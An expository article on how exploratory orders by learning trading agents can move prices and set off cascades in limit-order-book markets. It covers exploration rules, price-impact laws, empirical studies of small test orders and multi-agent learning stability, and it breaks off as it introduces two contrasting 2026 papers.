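# Exploration by learning agents in shared markets, and how it can set off cascades

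## What exploration means in a market of automated traders

In machine learning, exploration means taking an action to learn its result rather than because it currently looks best. Any program that learns from experience has to explore sometimes, because it has no record of what an untried action brings. In a financial market, the trial action is an order to buy or sell. The order can shift the price and the list of standing offers, and other traders' software reads both. In a busy market, this usually has little effect. But automated programs have more than once driven prices a long way in minutes by reacting to each other's trades, most famously in the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and a learning program's trial order could start such a run.

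### Exploring and exploiting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on the subject, explains exploration with a trip to the supermarket. A shopper knows one route that works. Taking it every time is exploitation, which means using what one already knows, while trying another street is exploration. The other street will probably waste a few minutes today, but if it turns out to be shorter, the shopper can use it for as long as they live in the neighbourhood, so exploring isn't worthwhile for someone who is moving away next week.

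A trading program faces the same choice. Say a broker's program has to buy 50,000 shares for a pension fund, and buying 100 at a time has so far cost little. Buying 500 at a time might be even cheaper, or much more expensive. Past data may not show which if nobody sent 500-share orders in similar conditions, so the program has to send a few to find out. These are exploratory orders, meaning orders sent wholly or partly to learn how the market responds.

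There is decent evidence that real traders place such orders. *Exploratory Trading* (Clark-Joseph, 2012) used regulatory records that identify each account in the market for E-mini futures on the S&P 500 share index. Eight of the 30 high-frequency traders in the sample made money overall on the orders they used to initiate trades, but all eight consistently lost money on the smallest of those orders. Market activity just after a trader's small order helped explain that trader's results on later, larger orders, but explained little or nothing about other traders' results. We would expect this pattern if the traders accepted losses on small orders to gain information. The records contain orders but not source code, so they don't show whether a learning algorithm or a hand-written rule sent them.

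Unlike the streets in the supermarket comparison, a market changes in response to what each trader does. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general case as a closed loop in which several agents act, the shared environment responds to their combined actions, and each agent gets new observations and rewards. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (2026) applies this idea to a simulated market in which every trader is a reinforcement-learning program. The traders actually react to each order, whereas a conventional simulator would estimate their reactions with a formula. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, adds that each agent's learning changes the environment the others face, and that exploration has side effects on the whole system as the number of such agents grows. This is plausible, but the survey does not measure how large the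 side effects are.

### Random trials and softmax choice

A program needs a rule for when to explore. Such rules usually start from a running estimate of the reward each action will bring. A greedy program always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it may never collect evidence that a neglected action is better.

The epsilon-greedy rule is a crude fix for this. With probability 1 − ε (epsilon) the program takes the action that looks best, and with probability ε it picks one at random. If ε is 0.1 and there are ten actions, every action has at least a 1% chance each time, however bad it looks. A program that decides once a second through a six-and-a-half-hour trading day makes 23,400 decisions, so it would take each of its worse-looking actions about 234 times. Including an action such as "sell 20,000 shares at any price" would therefore be a serious design error.

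Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann exploration, ties the chance of a trial to how promising the action looks:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

Here Q(a) is the estimated reward of action a, the sum runs over every available action b, and τ (tau) is the temperature, a positive number. A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, and as the temperature approaches zero the rule becomes greedy. If the estimates of two actions differ by 2, the worse one has about a 2% chance of being chosen at temperature 0.5, 12% at temperature 1, and about 38% at temperature 4.

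Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets the two rules side by side for a program with two actions, an ε of 0.1 and a temperature of 1. These are the chances of taking the worse-looking action:

| Estimated rewards | Epsilon-greedy | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 9.00 | 5% | close to 0% |
| 4.00 and 6.00 | 5% | 12% |
| 4.90 and 5.10 | 5% | 45% |

When epsilon-greedy explores, it tries a terrible action as often as one that is nearly as good as the best. Softmax favors actions whose estimated values are close to the best, which may make it seem safer for a market. But those estimates may be wrong, especially early on. Softmax also depends on the units used, so at the same temperature, the odds of choosing between two orders are quite different if they are scored in thousands of dollars instead of dollars.

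Designers can also lower ε or the temperature as learning proceeds, as *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of an online textbook, describes for both rules. A mature learner then sends fewer trial orders than a new one. Neither rule accounts for how often the program has tried an action, so other methods add a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Murphy mentions another variant that repeats a randomly chosen action for several steps so that the program does not keep switching between actions. This often works well, but in a market it would turn one stray sell order into several in a row, which would look much more like a real seller.

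### Which programs count as learning agents

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to the results it observes. The clearest example is a reinforcement learner that keeps updating its estimates after each profit or loss as it trades.

Models that firms retrain at intervals were far more common, at least until recently. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, investigated a sample of high-frequency trading firms in 2022. According to its report, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, 80% to 100% of these firms' algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component. Almost all of it was supervised learning. A model predicted a price from the state of the market, often using hundreds or thousands of inputs, and fixed code turned the prediction into an order. The firms updated the models' weights regularly, which could change how the algorithms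 behaved. None used reinforcement learning. A price predictor like this learns without exploring, because no part of the system places orders to learn from their results. It matters here mostly because it reacts to other programs' exploratory orders.

By April 2026 the regulator's view had changed only partly. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) says that firms may use self-learning algorithms to generate signals or improve the execution of orders, but that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread. For now, markets full of freely exploring programs exist mostly in simulations.

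Language-model agents are odder because they can adapt within a task while their weights stay fixed. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a simulated trader is instructed to write an order each period, along with up to 60 words of notes to itself for the next period. It can record a bad result in the notes and change its next order in response. It is hard to tell how much such an agent explores, since its designer sets no ε. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested language models on simple repeated choices and varied the names of the actions. Informative names made the models explore less, which helped when the names matched the real rewards and hurt badly when they did not. Action names in trading, such as "hedge" and "dump", have many associations, so the choice of names could plausibly change how many exploratory orders reach the market.

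Developers can train a program in a simulator and freeze its policy before they let it trade. The policy is the rule that turns what the program observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A program with a frozen policy no longer explores in the strict sense, even if it still picks some actions at random, because the market's response can't change the policy.

Memory complicates this because some policies, as Murphy notes, carry a summary of past observations forward. They typically do not plan actions to gather information, but such behaviour can arise from meta-learning, which trains a program to learn. Such a program could probe the market at ten o'clock and act on the result five minutes later without any change to its weights. A language model with a notepad could do the same. So the test is whether the result of a trial can change a later action, wherever the program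 stores that result.

### The order book and its participants

Most electronic exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book. Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*, found the mechanism in more than half of the world's financial markets. A limit order states a size and the worst price its sender will accept, and if nobody will trade at that price yet, it waits in the book. A market order trades at once against the orders already waiting. An invented book with five lines is enough to show the mechanics:

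| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.01 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 400 |

The highest buying price, $9.99, is the bid, and the lowest selling price, $10.01, is the ask. The gap between them is the spread, and the midpoint is $10.00. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell at once without moving the price far, and this book has little of it.

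Now a market order to buy 400 shares arrives. The exchange fills the first 200 at $10.01, which uses up the shares offered at that price, and the other 200 at $10.02, so the buyer pays an average of $10.015 a share. The ask is now $10.02, with 100 shares left there, and the midpoint has risen by half a cent to $10.005. This rise in the midpoint is the order's price impact. An order for only 100 shares would have left the ask at $10.01 but halved the number of shares waiting there, and other programs can see that change too.

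*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) does the same exercise with a snapshot of the book for Microsoft shares. A buy order for 2,000 shares at no more than $24.08 each meets offers of 1,000 shares at $24.069, 500 at $24.07 and 200 at $24.08. The order uses up all three lines of offers, buying 1,700 shares at the prices the sellers had set. Under the matching rules that Gould and colleagues describe, the remaining 300 then wait in the book as a new bid at $24.08, which raises the best bid.

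Market makers place many of the waiting orders. They continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. They risk holding stock they do not want and trading with someone who knows more than they do. A market maker who suspects that an incoming order comes from a better-informed trader has good reason to move or cancel quotes, even if the order was only an exploring agent's trial.

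High-frequency traders use programs that react within milliseconds. They hold positions very briefly and, according to Clark-Joseph, try to end the day owning almost nothing. Many high-frequency firms also make markets.

Thin order books like the invented one exaggerate the effect of a single order. Clark-Joseph reports that a single order in the E-mini market rarely uses up all the contracts at the best price, because so many are waiting there. Most of the effect comes afterwards, when other traders either add new orders at that price or cancel their remaining ones.

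### Triggers, amplifiers and cascades

Suppose a learner sent the 400-share order to find out what 400 shares cost. Other traders' programs receive the new prices, but nothing in the data marks the order as an experiment. One program, which buys whenever the price ticks up, takes the last 100 shares at $10.02, and the ask becomes $10.03. A market maker's program then raises its quotes. If each reaction is smaller than the one before, the price movement dies away. If the reactions grow, the movement becomes a cascade, in which each automated reaction triggers more. The cascade continues until other traders step in or a rule stops it, such as a limit on one program's orders or a halt for the entire market.

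According to the factsheet that accompanies AFM's *AI in Capital Markets*, trading models that are similar or rely on the same inputs can react in correlated ways and amplify small shocks into larger market movements.

The event that starts a cascade is its trigger, and a program whose response makes the next price move larger is an amplifier. Without amplifiers, the trigger still moves the price, but only by about as much as its own size warrants. Removing the trigger prevents a cascade at that moment, though something else may start one an hour later. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) used detailed records of E-mini trading to study the crash of May 2010. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger it, but that their responses to unusually heavy selling made it worse.

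A learning agent may start a run of selling with an exploratory trade, or it may have learned to sell when prices fall and so feed a run that something else began. The two problems need different remedies. A cap on the size of one program's orders makes it less likely that a single large order will start a run, but it does very little to stop a hundred programs from all selling when the price drops.

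Nobody has shown that the programs in the best-known real cases were exploring. In May 2010, an automated program was selling a large block of futures at a rate set to a fixed share of recent trading volume. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent a large number of unintended orders. Both cases are good evidence of how a disturbance spreads and which controls work, but they cannot show how often exploration causes one. The evidence on that question is thinner and consists mainly of trading records like Clark-Joseph's and experiments in simulated markets.

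## How an exploratory order moves the price

An exploratory order affects other traders by using up liquidity and by changing the data that their programs read. In the invented order book, where buyers bid for 300 shares at $9.99, a trial purchase of 100 shares cuts the number on offer at $10.01 from 200 to 100. The order imbalance at the best prices (shares waiting to buy minus shares waiting to sell, divided by the total) rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A program that uses this number to forecast prices will predict a rise. The trade also adds to the day's volume and changes the record of recent purchases and sales.

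The data can matter even when the trade takes nothing from the order book. Nearly half of US share trading happens away from the exchanges. *There When You Don't Need It*, a 2025 working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, found that small exchange orders inside the spread disappear for less than a millisecond around an off-exchange trade. The trade may not be the cause, since the trade and the disappearance could both be responses to the same news. Still, the finding gives an idea of the speeds involved. Clark-Joseph estimated that in the E-mini futures market of 2010, it took 15 to 40 milliseconds to send an order and learn how other traders had responded.

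### The square-root rule

Traders usually split a large order into small pieces and execute them over minutes, hours or days. Researchers call the whole sequence a metaorder. Its average price impact follows a simple rule:

I = Y·σ·√(Q/V)

I is the average price change between the start and the end of the metaorder, as a fraction of the price. Q is the metaorder's total size, and V is the whole market's daily trading volume. The daily volatility, σ (sigma), is roughly the size of a typical day's price move. Y is a number, usually not far from 1, that researchers estimate from data.

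Suppose Y is 1 and daily volatility is 2%. An order for 1% of daily volume then moves the price by 2% × √0.01, or 0.20%. An order a hundredth that size, for 0.01% of daily volume, moves it by 2% × √0.0001, or 0.02%, which is a tenth as much. Shrinking a trial order therefore reduces its impact less than proportionally.

The best evidence for the rule comes from Japan. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. The power of Q that best fitted each of 2,299 stock samples averaged 0.489. Simulated data with a true power of exactly one half also gave 0.489, so the small shortfall from one half probably comes from the estimation method. Y averaged 0.84. For Apple shares, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found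 a lower Y of 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. With these values, the 1% order would move the price by between 0.07% and 0.17%.

Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, write that the rule holds across asset types, trading venues and periods. Surprisingly, the speed of execution hardly changes the impact. A trader whose buying makes up 0.1% of market volume has about the same impact as one who buys the same total ten times faster.

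Nobody has settled why the rule holds. Bouchaud and his co-authors doubt a recent explanation by Bonart because it would require participants in an anonymous market to work out which trades came from the same trader. They favor a mechanical cause, in which impact depends on the volumes that have to balance. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) supports this view by showing, with Tokyo data, that artificial metaorders made by randomly scrambling traders' identities had the same impact as real ones. If the cause is mechanical, a purchase made only to learn something moves the price about as much as a purchase by someone with good information, though the effect tends to fade after the metaorder ends.

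### Very small and very sudden orders

The 0.02% figure for the small order is less certain than the 0.20% for the large one. *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2018) studied about 8 million metaorders that institutional investors placed in US shares between 2007 and 2010. Impact followed the square-root rule well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume, but was roughly proportional to size below 0.1%. In the example, an order for 0.1% of daily volume moves the price by 0.063%. If impact is proportional to size below that point, the 0.01% order would move the price by only about 0.006%.

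Other data suggest that the square-root rule holds for much smaller orders. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) built artificial metaorders from trades in Eurostoxx futures and found that their price impact closely followed the square root of their size over a ten-thousandfold range. The results became noisy only below 0.0005% of daily volume. In the Tokyo data, even single orders followed the rule once the market had had time to absorb them. For the 0.01% order, an estimated price move anywhere from 0.006% to 0.02% seems defensible.

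Part of the disagreement may come from other people's orders. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, used almost the same US data but measured price changes from the market's open to its close. The smallest orders seemed to have the same impact regardless of size. This is because several funds often buy the same stock on the same day, so a tiny purchase appears to cause a rise that much larger purchases helped to produce. On days with only one recorded metaorder in a stock, the square-root rule fitted almost perfectly.

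The rule also has limits for large or fast orders. Above about 10% of daily volume, the data are hard to interpret, partly because traders may buy more when the price falls and less when it rises. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) adds that the rule applies when execution is neither too fast nor too slow. The publicly displayed orders in a stock typically amount to about 1% of daily volume. A badly designed learner that sent its 1% trial as one market order could therefore use up most of the displayed orders, and the price might move far more than 0.20%.

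### The small losing orders in E-mini futures

Clark-Joseph's study is the closest published look at what real traders might gain from exploratory orders. His records covered 17 September to 1 November 2010 and included orders, changes and cancellations as well as trades, timed to the millisecond. From 41,778 accounts, he selected those that never built up large positions relative to their trading and ended each day with positions close to where they had started. He classed the 30 busiest as high-frequency traders, and they took part in 46.7% of all trading volume.

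An E-mini trader who buys at the ask needs the price to rise by about $6.40 a contract to cover half the spread and the fees. Clark-Joseph took each order that initiated a trade and measured the price change over the next 50 such orders. For the eight profitable accounts, the average favorable move was about $7.80 after orders for more than 20 contracts, but about $4.10 after orders for 20 or fewer. These small orders made up 61% of the orders the eight accounts used to initiate trades, but less than 5% of the volume. They cost each account about $7,150 a day, or 7% of its daily profit.

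Traders sometimes accept a loss to get rid of unwanted holdings, but that cannot fully explain why the smallest orders lost money. More than half of the small orders moved the account further from a zero position, and the smallest of those lost money too.

In this market the direction of the next order is easy to predict. After a purchase, the next order that initiates a trade is another purchase about 75% of the time. How sellers will respond is much harder to predict. They may replace the offers that the purchase used up, which holds the price in place, or cancel more of them, so that further buying drives the price up. A trader can find out which is happening by buying a contract or two and watching the order book.

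In Clark-Joseph's model, such a test is worth sending when the expected gain from the information exceeds the cost of the test. In an example with invented numbers, trading one contract costs 0.6 of a tick, the smallest price step. There is a 50% chance of a predictable wave of buying or selling and a 10% chance that liquidity is fragile. If both happen, the price moves by one tick and the trader earns 0.4 of a tick on each contract in a follow-up order. With a follow-up of 100 contracts, the expected gain from knowing the state of liquidity is 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2 ticks, which exceeds the 0.6 of a tick that a one-contract test costs. If the trader can follow up with only 20 contracts, the expected gain falls to 0.4 of a tick and the test isn't worth sending.

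Clark-Joseph looked for this behaviour in the records by checking how the waiting orders at the best prices changed immediately after each small order. After a test purchase, for example, fewer sell orders or more buy orders suggest that the price will rise easily. After tests with results like this, the eight accounts placed orders 12% to 16% larger than after other tests, for the same predicted price change.

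Everyone could see the order book change, but trading was anonymous, so only the sender knew which small order was its own. The sender is like a driver whose traffic light turns green as she arrives. A pedestrian can't tell whether the car triggered the light or the driver had been following the rhythm of earlier lights. The driver knows why she arrived when she did, so she learns more about how the light works. A trader who sees somebody else buy and sellers cancel their offers is in the pedestrian's position, because the same piece of news may have caused both.

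The evidence that the tests were profitable is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. The extra profit that Clark-Joseph could link directly to the tests covered only 4% to 33% of their cost, depending on where he set the cutoff for a small order. That profit doesn't include the benefit of avoiding bad trades. When he used simulated trading strategies to estimate that benefit as well, the gains exceeded the costs by about 15%, or by more than a third under a stricter rule. But the simulations pooled the tests of all eight accounts, so they relied on information that no single trader had.

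The follow-up orders probably matter more for market stability than the tests do. They are larger, they push the price in the direction it is already likely to go, and the trader sends them when liquidity is fragile. Clark-Joseph raises the possibility that trading ahead of predictable demand could destabilize prices if other traders chase price moves.

Later studies give some support to the idea that traders send tiny orders as tests. *1-share orders and trades* (Davis, Roseman and colleagues, 2017) found that one-share trades made up 3.65% of all trades on Nasdaq in 2012. About half were fragments of larger orders, but 35% were intentional. One-share trades were more likely than other trades of under 100 shares to meet hidden orders, which the public book does not show. Trading picked up right after one-share trades.

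A small order can instead be the first instalment of a larger trade. Bae (2015), in *Essays on Market Microstructure*, found that large traders in Korean index futures began their big trades with small ones in the same direction, and that short-term traders consistently anticipated the rest. There is also some doubt about how far Clark-Joseph's results generalize. *Anticipatory Traders and Trading Speed* (2018) found that most traders who anticipated short-term price trends in crude oil futures were too slow to count as high-frequency traders, and that many struggled to keep their strategies going. That study did not test for exploratory orders, so it is weak evidence against them.

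### When many learners explore at once

The market reacts mainly to net flow, meaning purchases minus sales, however many traders it comes from. Suppose 100 learners each send one exploratory order of the same size. One could estimate their combined impact by taking the square root of each order's size and adding the results, or by adding up the orders first and taking the square root of the total. *Co-impact* tested both methods on US metaorders, and the second fitted much better.

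If each learner chooses its side by an independent coin flip, most of the orders cancel out. The typical net flow is √100, or 10 orders. If the learners share a model or a trigger and all choose the same side, the net flow is 100. In between, it depends on the correlation ρ (rho) between any two learners' choices, which is 0 for independent choices and 1 if they always match. For N learners who are equally likely to buy or sell, the typical net flow is

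√(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

The table applies this to 100 orders of 0.01% of daily volume each, with Y at 1 and daily volatility at 2% as before.

| Correlation between learners | Typical net flow, in orders | Share of daily volume | Price impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 33 | 0.33% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 71 | 0.71% | 0.17% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.00% | 0.20% |

Even a weak correlation between learners' orders greatly increases the net flow when there are many learners. Among 10,000 learners, the typical net flow is 100 orders if they act independently and about 3,160 if their orders have a correlation of 0.1.

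Price impact grows with the square root of net flow, so ten times the flow moves the price only about three times as far. This limits the price move less if the orders all arrive in the same second. A hundred purchases of 0.01% of daily volume each add up to 1%, which is about as much as the whole visible book usually holds. Buys and sells cancel out in net flow, but both add to volume, so 100 trials still add 100 orders to the volume that some programs react to.

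Human-run funds already trade in correlated ways. The review *Order flow and price formation* (2021) identifies their similar strategies as probably the most important reason. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) found that the balance of buying and selling in US shares had become more closely aligned with momentum signals, which favor stocks that have recently risen. Learning agents could be correlated for additional reasons. Copies of one program might start from the same random seed, or agents might share a rule to explore after a jump in volatility. Most measurements so far of how strongly AI traders' choices are correlated come from simulations.

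### Learning the cost while trading

A learner that treats the market as fixed will usually underestimate the cost of its exploratory orders. If it trains on recorded data that its own orders don't change, the same offers reappear after each purchase, so it can buy at $10.01 again and again. In a real market, its first purchases raise the price of the later ones.

The square-root rule gives a rough estimate of the cost missing from the recording. Suppose a buy order for 50,000 shares at $10 is 1% of daily volume. By the time it is filled, it has raised the price by 0.20%. The impact builds up along the same square-root curve during execution, so the buyer pays on average two-thirds of that increase, or 0.13%, above the starting price. This adds about $670 to a $500,000 purchase.

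Other traders create a further gap between results on recorded data and results in the live market, even when the learner's own orders are too small to move the price. Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *The good, the bad, and latency*, sent over three million minimum-size orders to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in one week, each meant to trade immediately at the best displayed price. Losing orders almost always filled, but orders that would have made money had a significant chance of failing because the order book changed before they arrived. A backtest, which tests a strategy on past data, will overstate profits if it assumes that every order fills at the displayed price. Albers and colleagues propose correcting the backtest with an estimate of each order's chance of failing to fill.

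Live trading avoids these errors but makes the impact hard to measure. At a daily volatility of 2%, prices typically move about 0.1% in a minute for unrelated reasons, which is five times the 0.02% impact of the small order. If the learner measures the price a minute after each trial, it needs about 100 trials to reduce the standard error to half the size of the effect. If all of these trials are purchases made on the same day, they add up to 1% of daily volume and together amount to a large order.

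Correlated learners can mislead one another in the opposite direction. If 100 of them buy at once and the price rises by 0.20%, a learner that ignores the others will attribute the whole rise to its own order, which by the rule would have moved the price by only 0.02% on its own.

*Adaptive Execution* (Park and Van Roy, 2012) explains why this kind of overestimate can last a long time. The paper simulates a trader that has to learn the impact of its orders while trading for profit. Each price change in the model is the sum of three parts: a predictable change, the impact of the trader's present and past orders, and random noise. Some of the impact is permanent, and the rest fades as other traders correct the price. If the trader estimates the impact from the data so far and trades as if the estimate were correct, an overestimate will make it trade less. Trading less produces less data, so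 the mistake may go uncorrected.

Park and Van Roy's method, CTRACE, pulls the estimates of price impact toward zero, so that the trader is more likely to underestimate the impact and keep trading. It also updates the estimates only when the data are informative enough and a minimum time has passed, which prevents wild swings. In simulations, CTRACE earned more than the obvious approach and much more than an earlier reinforcement-learning algorithm. They also proved that its expected total shortfall, compared with a trader who knew the true impact from the start, grows very slowly, at most in proportion to the square of the logarithm of time.

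A trader learns something about price impact from every order, but the simulations showed that exploring more than ordinary trading would can bring the trader a significant benefit. CTRACE maximizes one trader's risk-adjusted profit and does not account for how its extra trades affect everyone else's prices. A trader using it therefore has no reason to explore less for the sake of the market, unless someone caps live trials.

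The model also assumes that impact is proportional to order size, contrary to the square-root rule, and that the true impact stays constant while the trader learns. Park and Van Roy acknowledge that real traders have to keep re-estimating impact as venues and participants change. If the other participants are learning too, the trader's own experiments may help change the impact being estimated.

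## How other learning agents adjust to one agent's exploration

A trial order can move the price for a few minutes. If the other traders in the market are learning too, it also changes the results they learn from, so it can change how they trade afterwards. The rewards each agent is trying to estimate shift whenever another agent changes its behaviour, a difficulty that machine-learning researchers call non-stationarity.

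Suppose a program earns $100 each morning by selling some shares at the market's opening. It updates its estimate of these earnings daily, keeping 90% of the old figure and adding 10% of the latest result. Then a second learner tries selling at the opening, finds it profitable and continues. The extra selling lowers the price, and the first program's sale now earns only $40. Ten days later, its estimate is still about $61. If selling at noon would earn $50, the program takes 18 days to switch. Its departure makes the opening more profitable for the second learner, whose estimate is now out of date.

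Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* that proofs that a lone learner will settle on a good strategy do not generally hold when other agents are learning too. Forgetting old experience faster helps a little. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) empty each agent's memory after every training episode so that it learns only from recent experience. But an agent that forgets quickly has fewer results to average, so chance has more influence on what it learns.

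### Temperature and resting points

Q-learning is a common kind of reinforcement learning in which the agent keeps a running estimate, Q, of what each action is worth. Theorists often pair it with softmax choice and study a smoothed version, in which the agent's probabilities change continuously:

(dxᵢ/dt) / xᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) − T × (ln xᵢ − Σ xⱼ ln xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the probability of action i, rᵢ is its reward given what the other agents are currently doing, r̄ is the agent's average reward, and T is the softmax temperature. The first bracket raises the probability of actions that earn more than average. The second pulls all the probabilities toward equality, more strongly at higher temperatures.

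The agent stops adjusting when the two effects cancel for every action. That requires rᵢ − T ln xᵢ to be the same for all of them, which gives

xᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(rⱼ/T)

At a resting point, each agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(reward/T). Each agent's rewards depend on what the others do, so this has to hold for all agents at once. Economists call such a point a quantal response equilibrium. As T approaches zero, it approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

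The smoothed equation updates every action with its average reward, including actions the agent did not take, so agents can learn about an action without trying it. T measures only how evenly the agents spread their choices. The model therefore includes how exploration disturbs other agents, but not the information that makes it worthwhile for the explorer.

A small example shows what temperature does. One program has shares to sell and another wants to buy them, and each day both choose between trading at 10 a.m. and at 3 p.m. They earn 1 each if they choose the same time and 0 otherwise. If x is the probability that each of them picks 10 a.m., that choice earns x and the other earns 1 − x, so a resting point satisfies

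x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2x − 1)/T))

An even mix, x = 0.5, always solves this equation, but it is stable when T is above 0.5 and unstable when T is below 0.5. Say the buyer's probability of choosing 10 a.m. drifts from 50% to 51%. The seller responds by moving about 1/(2T) percentage points in the same direction. At T = 1 the seller moves half a point, the buyer then moves a quarter of a point, and the disturbance dies out. At T = 0.4 the seller moves 1.25 points, the buyer then moves about 1.56, and the two programs keep reinforcing each other until they have a convention.

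| Temperature | Stable chance of choosing 10 a.m. |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.49 | 38% or 62% |
| 0.40 | 14% or 86% |
| 0.30 | 5% or 95% |
| 0.20 | 1% or 99% |

Below the border temperature, the two programs' early luck determines which convention they end up with. The border depends on the stakes, so if a match paid $100 instead of $1, the border would be at a temperature of 50.

### Sudden and lasting changes

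In that game the change is gradual because the two conventions are equally good and branch smoothly from the even mix. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied games with unequal payoffs, where a tiny increase in exploration can make a resting point disappear.

One of their examples is the Stag Hunt. To put it in market terms, imagine two market makers who choose between offering large and small quantities. If both offer large quantities, they earn 3 each. If both offer small ones, they earn 1.5 each. A market maker who offers a large quantity alone has to absorb all the selling and earns 0, while the cautious one earns 2. (The payoffs are from the paper. The market makers are an invention, and real ones may face quite different payoffs.)

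With these payoffs, the resting-point equation has a solution at a temperature of 0.36 in which each of the two market makers offers a large quantity 85% of the time. At 0.37, that resting point no longer exists, and at the only one left, they offer large quantities about 2% of the time. Lowering the temperature back to 0.36 doesn't restore the old behaviour, because the cautious resting point is also stable at that temperature and the agents are already there.

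In Leonardos and Piliouras's simulations of this game, exploration rises and then falls to zero, and the agents stay with the worse convention permanently. One agent can cause this by exploring enough. The agents settle on small quantities because they are the safer choice, earning 1.75 on average against a partner who picks at random, compared with 1.5 for large quantities.

The same mechanism can help when the safer convention is also the better one, because a burst of exploration then moves agents out of the worse one. In a game with ten actions per player, Leonardos and Piliouras started the learners from 100 different positions. The learners got stuck in various places, but all of them reached the best outcome after exploration rose and fell. Leonardos and Piliouras also proved that the gain or loss from exploring can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game.

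The jump is not always permanent, so not every burst of exploration will have a lasting effect on a market. In Battle of the Sexes, a game where both players want to coordinate but prefer different conventions, the final outcome depends on when and how strongly each player explores. The agents' current settings are therefore not enough to predict their behaviour. Two groups with the same temperature today may behave differently because one of them explored more last month.

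### Why larger groups are harder to settle

Some groups of learners never stop changing their strategies. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, drew payoffs at random, held them fixed and let the players learn. Some groups settled on fixed strategies and others cycled. Many became chaotic, so that a tiny difference in starting strategies eventually led to completely different behaviour. In one three-player game with 20 actions per player, the probability of one action varied over time by as much as a factor of 10²⁰.

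Their model has two settings: α, the rate at which players forget, and β, how strongly they favor the actions that have scored best. The ratio α/β plays the part of the temperature. When the players' payoffs are unrelated to one another, the learners settle only if

α/β > √(e × (p − 1))

where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. In the model's units, the threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. The formula assumes that each player has a huge number of possible actions. Sanders and colleagues could simulate only up to five players, and with so few players and actions the theory matched the simulations roughly but not exactly.

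The turbulence came in bursts with calm spells between them, even though the payoffs never changed and no news arrived. Prices in real financial markets also have calm and volatile spells, but this is weak evidence that learning causes the pattern there, because news can arrive in bursts too.

In *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics*, Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023) calculated how much exploration is enough to guarantee that Q-learning agents settle. The amount rises with the number of agents, so in a market with thousands of them, each would have to act almost at random for the guarantee to hold.

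Later work avoided this by limiting how many others each agent deals with. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) studies agents that play separate two-player games with their neighbours in a network. The condition for stability includes the number of neighbours but not the total number of agents. In a test with 50 agents playing a variant of rock-paper-scissors, a temperature of about 0.3 was enough for them to settle when they formed a ring, with two neighbours each. The temperature had to be much higher when everyone played everyone.

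Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extended the work to random networks and saw as many as 200 agents settle when each had few neighbours. They also proved that the agents will settle if

T > δ × ρ

where δ measures how far connected agents' interests coincide and ρ measures how densely the network connects them. If all agents have the same number of neighbours, ρ is that number. For 50 agents it is 2 in a ring and 49 when everyone plays everyone, so the guaranteed temperature is almost 25 times as high. The guarantee is cautious. Applied to the two programs choosing a trading time, it asks for a temperature above 2, when 0.5 is enough.

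Part of this effect arises because an agent's reward in these network games is the sum over all its neighbours, so an agent with more neighbours has more at stake in each choice. If the trading-time game had ten partners instead of one, the border would rise from 0.5 to 5 with summed rewards but stay at 0.5 with averaged rewards.

A single order book looks much more like the fully connected case than the ring, because every trader's orders affect the prices all the others face. Separate markets are closer to a sparse network, but traders who buy in one and sell in another link them. The sparse-network result is therefore more encouraging for agents that negotiate in pairs than for agents on an exchange.

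### Stabilising and harmful exploration

Two papers from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about exploration. Geng and colleagues found that it stabilizes learning and can help agents cooperate, but Weng and Lee, in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that it destroys cooperation.

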